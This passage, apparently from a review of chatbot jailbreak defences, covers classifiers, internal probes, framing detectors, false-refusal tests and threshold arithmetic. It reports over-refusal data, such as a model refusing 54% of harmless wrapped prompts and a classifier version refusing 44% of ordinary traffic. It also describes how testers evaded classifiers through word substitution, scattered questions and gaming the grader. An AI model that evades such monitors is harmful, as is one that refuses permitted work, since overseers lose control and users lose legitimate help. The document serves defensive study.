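| Wrapped requests only | 16.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 36.7% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| All four kinds | 14.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

A model trained only on harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless wrapped prompts. It also stopped fewer DAN-type prompts than the model trained on the balanced mixture, so the extra refusals did not improve protection against prompts from outside the collection.

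The 1.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers generated the 250 harmless test prompts by the same method as the training data. After balanced training, harmful prompts made by that method succeeded only 1.7% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the DAN-type prompts, which came from elsewhere. A new wrapper would probably succeed at least as often as the DAN-type prompts.

The method also needs a lot of data. Adding 2,000 examples helped substantially, but the model handled over 95% of test prompts properly only when the researchers added tens of thousands of both plain and wrapped requests. Its general abilities hardly suffered. Its score fell by 1.7% on one test of following instructions and rose on another.

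### Judging the answer

A filter that checks the reply doesn't need to infer why the user asked for a story, because a forbidden answer is still forbidden inside one.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic applied this idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and replies for each item, and programs translate them, paraphrase them and put them into known jailbreak wrappers. The developers train two classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new examples.

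One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the reply stops if the estimate passes a threshold. A single estimate that is too high too early can cut off a harmless answer, so the training gradually shifts from scoring every estimate separately to scoring the highest one so far.

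Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product.

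The participants tried methods that included role-play and DAN-style templates. Those who submitted the best reports mostly used plainer methods, such as rewording a harmful question as an innocent one or eliciting very long replies that happened to score points with the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these participants had exploited the grader more than beaten the classifiers.

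A revised version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more usable. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the success rate on an automated set of new jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The article also mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug-bounty programme, while the 2025 paper reports none, possibly because the article includes a later round of testing.

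A classifier that receives only the reply can miss a disguise set up in the request. Suppose a visitor tells the museum's chatbot to call the cabinet a pie, the hidden panel its crust and the hinge a raisin. The reply then reads like an odd recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the 2025 design by substituting words in this way and by scattering the pieces of a question through a longer text.

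These disguises can make the model's answers less accurate, so an attacker who gets past the filter may get a wrong answer. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the reply together with the request. They also tried versions that use less compute, in which a small first stage checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger second stage. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

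| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious attacks found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

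The gap between thirteen serious attacks on the older design and one on the newer isn't decisive, because the older design also faced 3.5 times as many attempts. If the two designs were equally robust and the discoveries were independent, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance about one time in seven. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

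None of the testers found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,736 hours, but that result depends on who was testing. Bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier sequence, while experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. The counts in the table all come from Anthropic's own programme. The UK government's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but this comparison doesn't show their results separately.

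Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. Measured against the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final design refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. The reduction in computing is much larger and much better established.

### Reading the model's internal state

Most of that last reduction comes from a linear probe, which reuses the hidden states the chatbot's model has already computed. For each token, the probe multiplies the numbers in those states by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

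During training, a program averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token can't cause a whole reply to be flagged. A window this short can also fit entirely inside a harmful passage, so the harmless parts of a long story don't lower its average. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

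z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose that positive scores indicate harm and the system blocks anything above zero. If a harmless story about a magician gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the weighted total is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, and the system lets the story continue. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. This suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the ordinary classifiers did.

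Anthropic also argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its output. That may be true, but the role-play wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues studied greatly weakened the harm signal at the point where the reply begins. A probe that keeps scoring as the reply grows has more chances to detect harm, but nobody appears to have tested one against these wrappers.

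In February 2026, Farzam and colleagues introduced ReDAct, a small network that separates a prompt's goal from its framing. It turns one of the model's hidden states into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. They trained it on GoalFrameBench, a collection of 6,269 prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote most of these by keeping either the goal or the framing of an existing prompt and changing the other.

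The museum's bedtime story about the cabinet and the supposed carpenter's question have the same goal, so training pulls their goal lists together. The bedtime stories about the cabinet and the lost rabbit have the same framing, so training pulls their framing lists together. Each list also moves away from those of prompts that don't share its goal or framing. The penalty for one pair is:

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

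Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two members of the pair, each s⁻ is the similarity to an unrelated prompt, and τ sets how sharply the penalty responds to differences. With τ = 1, if the similarity is 2 within the pair and 1 and 0 to two unrelated prompts, the fraction is 7.39/11.11 and the penalty is 0.41. If training raises the similarity within the pair to 4 and brings both others to 0, the penalty falls to 0.04. ReDAct also adds a penalty when the two lists overlap, and another when they lose information needed to rebuild the original hidden state.

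Farzam and colleagues separate framing from goal only partially, and deliberately leave some overlap. In Llama 3 8B, a prompt's framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing list, and its goal accounted for 18%.

Their detector, FrameShield, then measures how unusual a prompt's framing list is. It finds the main directions in which framing varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts and ignores those directions. Its score is the prompt's squared distance from the average in the remaining directions, and it flags a prompt whose score exceeds the 95th percentile expected for harmless ones. If harmless prompts behave as the method assumes, FrameShield flags about 5% of them by design.

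The table gives the share of GoalFrameBench test prompts that each detector classified correctly. One version of FrameShield reads the model's last layer, and the other reads whichever later layer best separated harmful from harmless prompts in a trial set.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 80% |
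| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 89% |

With the selected layer, FrameShield beat JBShield on every model, though its F1 score was lower on Llama 3 and Mistral (0.69 against 0.75). JBShield had a mean F1 score of 0.94 in its developers' tests but scored between 0.62 and 0.76 here. FrameShield may have had an advantage because ReDAct was trained on the same collection, and its score could also drop on prompts from another source.

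FrameShield detects suspicious framing regardless of the request's goal. Farzam and colleagues count this as a strength because the detector can catch new goals. But it also leaves little basis for treating the lost rabbit request differently from the cabinet request when both use the same suspicious framing. FrameShield would work better as a trigger for a closer check than as a ground for refusal.

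### Reasoning over a written policy

A developer can also give a general language model the written policy and the whole conversation, and ask it to reason about whether the policy has been broken. The museum's policy might allow anything about the cabinet's history and forbid anything that would let a reader work the panel. With the full conversation, the model could recognise "What does she touch next?" as a request for how to work the panel. The museum could change the policy by editing a paragraph, without retraining the model.

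The whole conversation matters because people seldom stop at one message. Giarrusso and colleagues counted an average of almost three adversarial prompts per conversation among the Rome students. They also used GPT-5 to detect jailbreaks, with and without their taxonomy of techniques in its instructions. A taxonomy can help a judge model recognise a technique such as a persona, but the model also needs a policy to tell whether the answer is forbidden.

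In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues directly compared their trained classifiers with versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were prompted, not trained, for the task, including one that reasoned step by step and another given 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than any of the prompted versions. Reasoning models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of how accurate prompting would be today.

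The computing required is a more lasting objection, since a large model that reasons about every message could use as much as the chatbot itself. A fast first stage reduces the problem. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's systems use a fast classifier to pick out high-risk topics and run more computationally intensive checks only on those. GLiGuard, designed by Zaratiana and colleagues, is a different compromise. It takes written descriptions of its labels along with the message, but produces scores directly, without reasoning about either.

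### Tests for false refusals

XSTest and the larger OR-Bench check whether a safeguard refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. A museum could test its chatbot this way by asking it how to saw a plank in half.

Such tests can miss false refusals that depend on the wrapper. In the WildJailbreak experiment, adding only harmful examples raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions slightly, from 8.4% to 10.0%, but raised refusals of harmless wrapped prompts from 0.8% to 54.4%. Developers who want to keep a chatbot usable for fiction therefore need to test it on prompts that contain fiction.

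Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. They allowed false alarms to rise by up to five percentage points on OR-Bench, but by only half a point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The looser limit makes sense for OR-Bench because its questions are deliberately borderline, and ordinary users rarely ask such questions.

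A low average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for a few users. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic in general. Most users never ask about chemistry, so a chemistry teacher could be refused every week while the overall rate stays under half a percent.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless messages than hostile ones. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile messages and flags 1% of the rest. Of 100,000 messages, 100 are hostile and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, about 9%, are correct.

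In general, if a share π of messages is hostile and the filter flags a share t of those and a share f of the harmless ones, the proportion of correct flags is:

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Because harmless messages are much more common than harmful ones, the false alarm rate f matters more than the catch rate t. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would only increase the proportion of flagged messages that are harmful from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.05%, with the catch rate still at 95%, would increase it to about 66%. At the 5% false alarm rate that FrameShield is designed to allow, it would be under 2%.

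The response to a flag matters as much as these proportions. If the museum banned everyone the filter flagged, it would ban more than ten innocent visitors for each hostile one. If a flag only triggers a second check, most people never notice it. In Anthropic's final design, the probe sends roughly 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges to a second check, and the system refuses about 50.

### Where to put the threshold

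One way to choose a threshold is to compare the harm of two mistakes. Let H be the harm of answering a hostile request and C the harm of refusing an honest one. If a message has probability p of being hostile, refusing it does less harm on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C / (C + H)

If answering a hostile message and refusing an honest one are equally bad, the filter should refuse when the probability that a message is hostile is above 50%. If answering a hostile message is 99 times worse, the filter should refuse above 1%, even though most of the people it refuses just above that threshold will be honest. The filter in the base-rate example stops 95 hostile messages but also refuses 999 honest ones. That is worthwhile only if answering a hostile message does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as refusing an honest one.

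People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about H and C. Supporters of a strict threshold point out that a company can't take back an answer, and that a refused user can usually look elsewhere. Supporters of a looser threshold reply that a determined attacker will try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, while an honest user who asks once may just be refused. On this view, a company would do better to watch for repeated attempts than to refuse more single messages.

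The argument about repeated attempts is weaker for weapons, where an attacker usually needs more than one answer. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has to complete a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. They based the 60% on their most successful tester, whose reports together contained detailed answers to at most six of the ten questions. For ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why an imperfect filter can still be worth its false refusals in this field.

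Weapons questions also suit a strict threshold because the possible harm is enormous and few people have an honest need for the most dangerous details. Developers can describe the forbidden content fairly precisely and still allow schoolwork. They can't draw such a line in fiction, because a murder in a novel and a confession to one can use the same sentences. Honest novelists also greatly outnumber people who use stories to extract harmful instructions. In politics, people disagree about what counts as harm, and a mistaken refusal can look like taking sides.

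Models already behave roughly in line with this reasoning. When Chu and colleagues asked their questions without any jailbreak, the nine models answered 3% of those about illegal activities, 8% of those about terrorism and 86% of those about political activities, although providers' policies restrict all three. Many of the political questions probably deserved an answer, since Chouldechova and colleagues thought few of them clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Chu and colleagues suggest that the people who rated replies during training paid less attention to categories that seemed less harmful, or that the companies chose to trade some safety for usefulness in those categories.

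A single threshold also can't suit every operator. Qwen3Guard, the Alibaba classifier that Young tested, has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe", which Zaratiana and colleagues describe as a way to handle policy-dependent cases. A publisher of crime novels could allow messages with that label, while a children's museum could block them.
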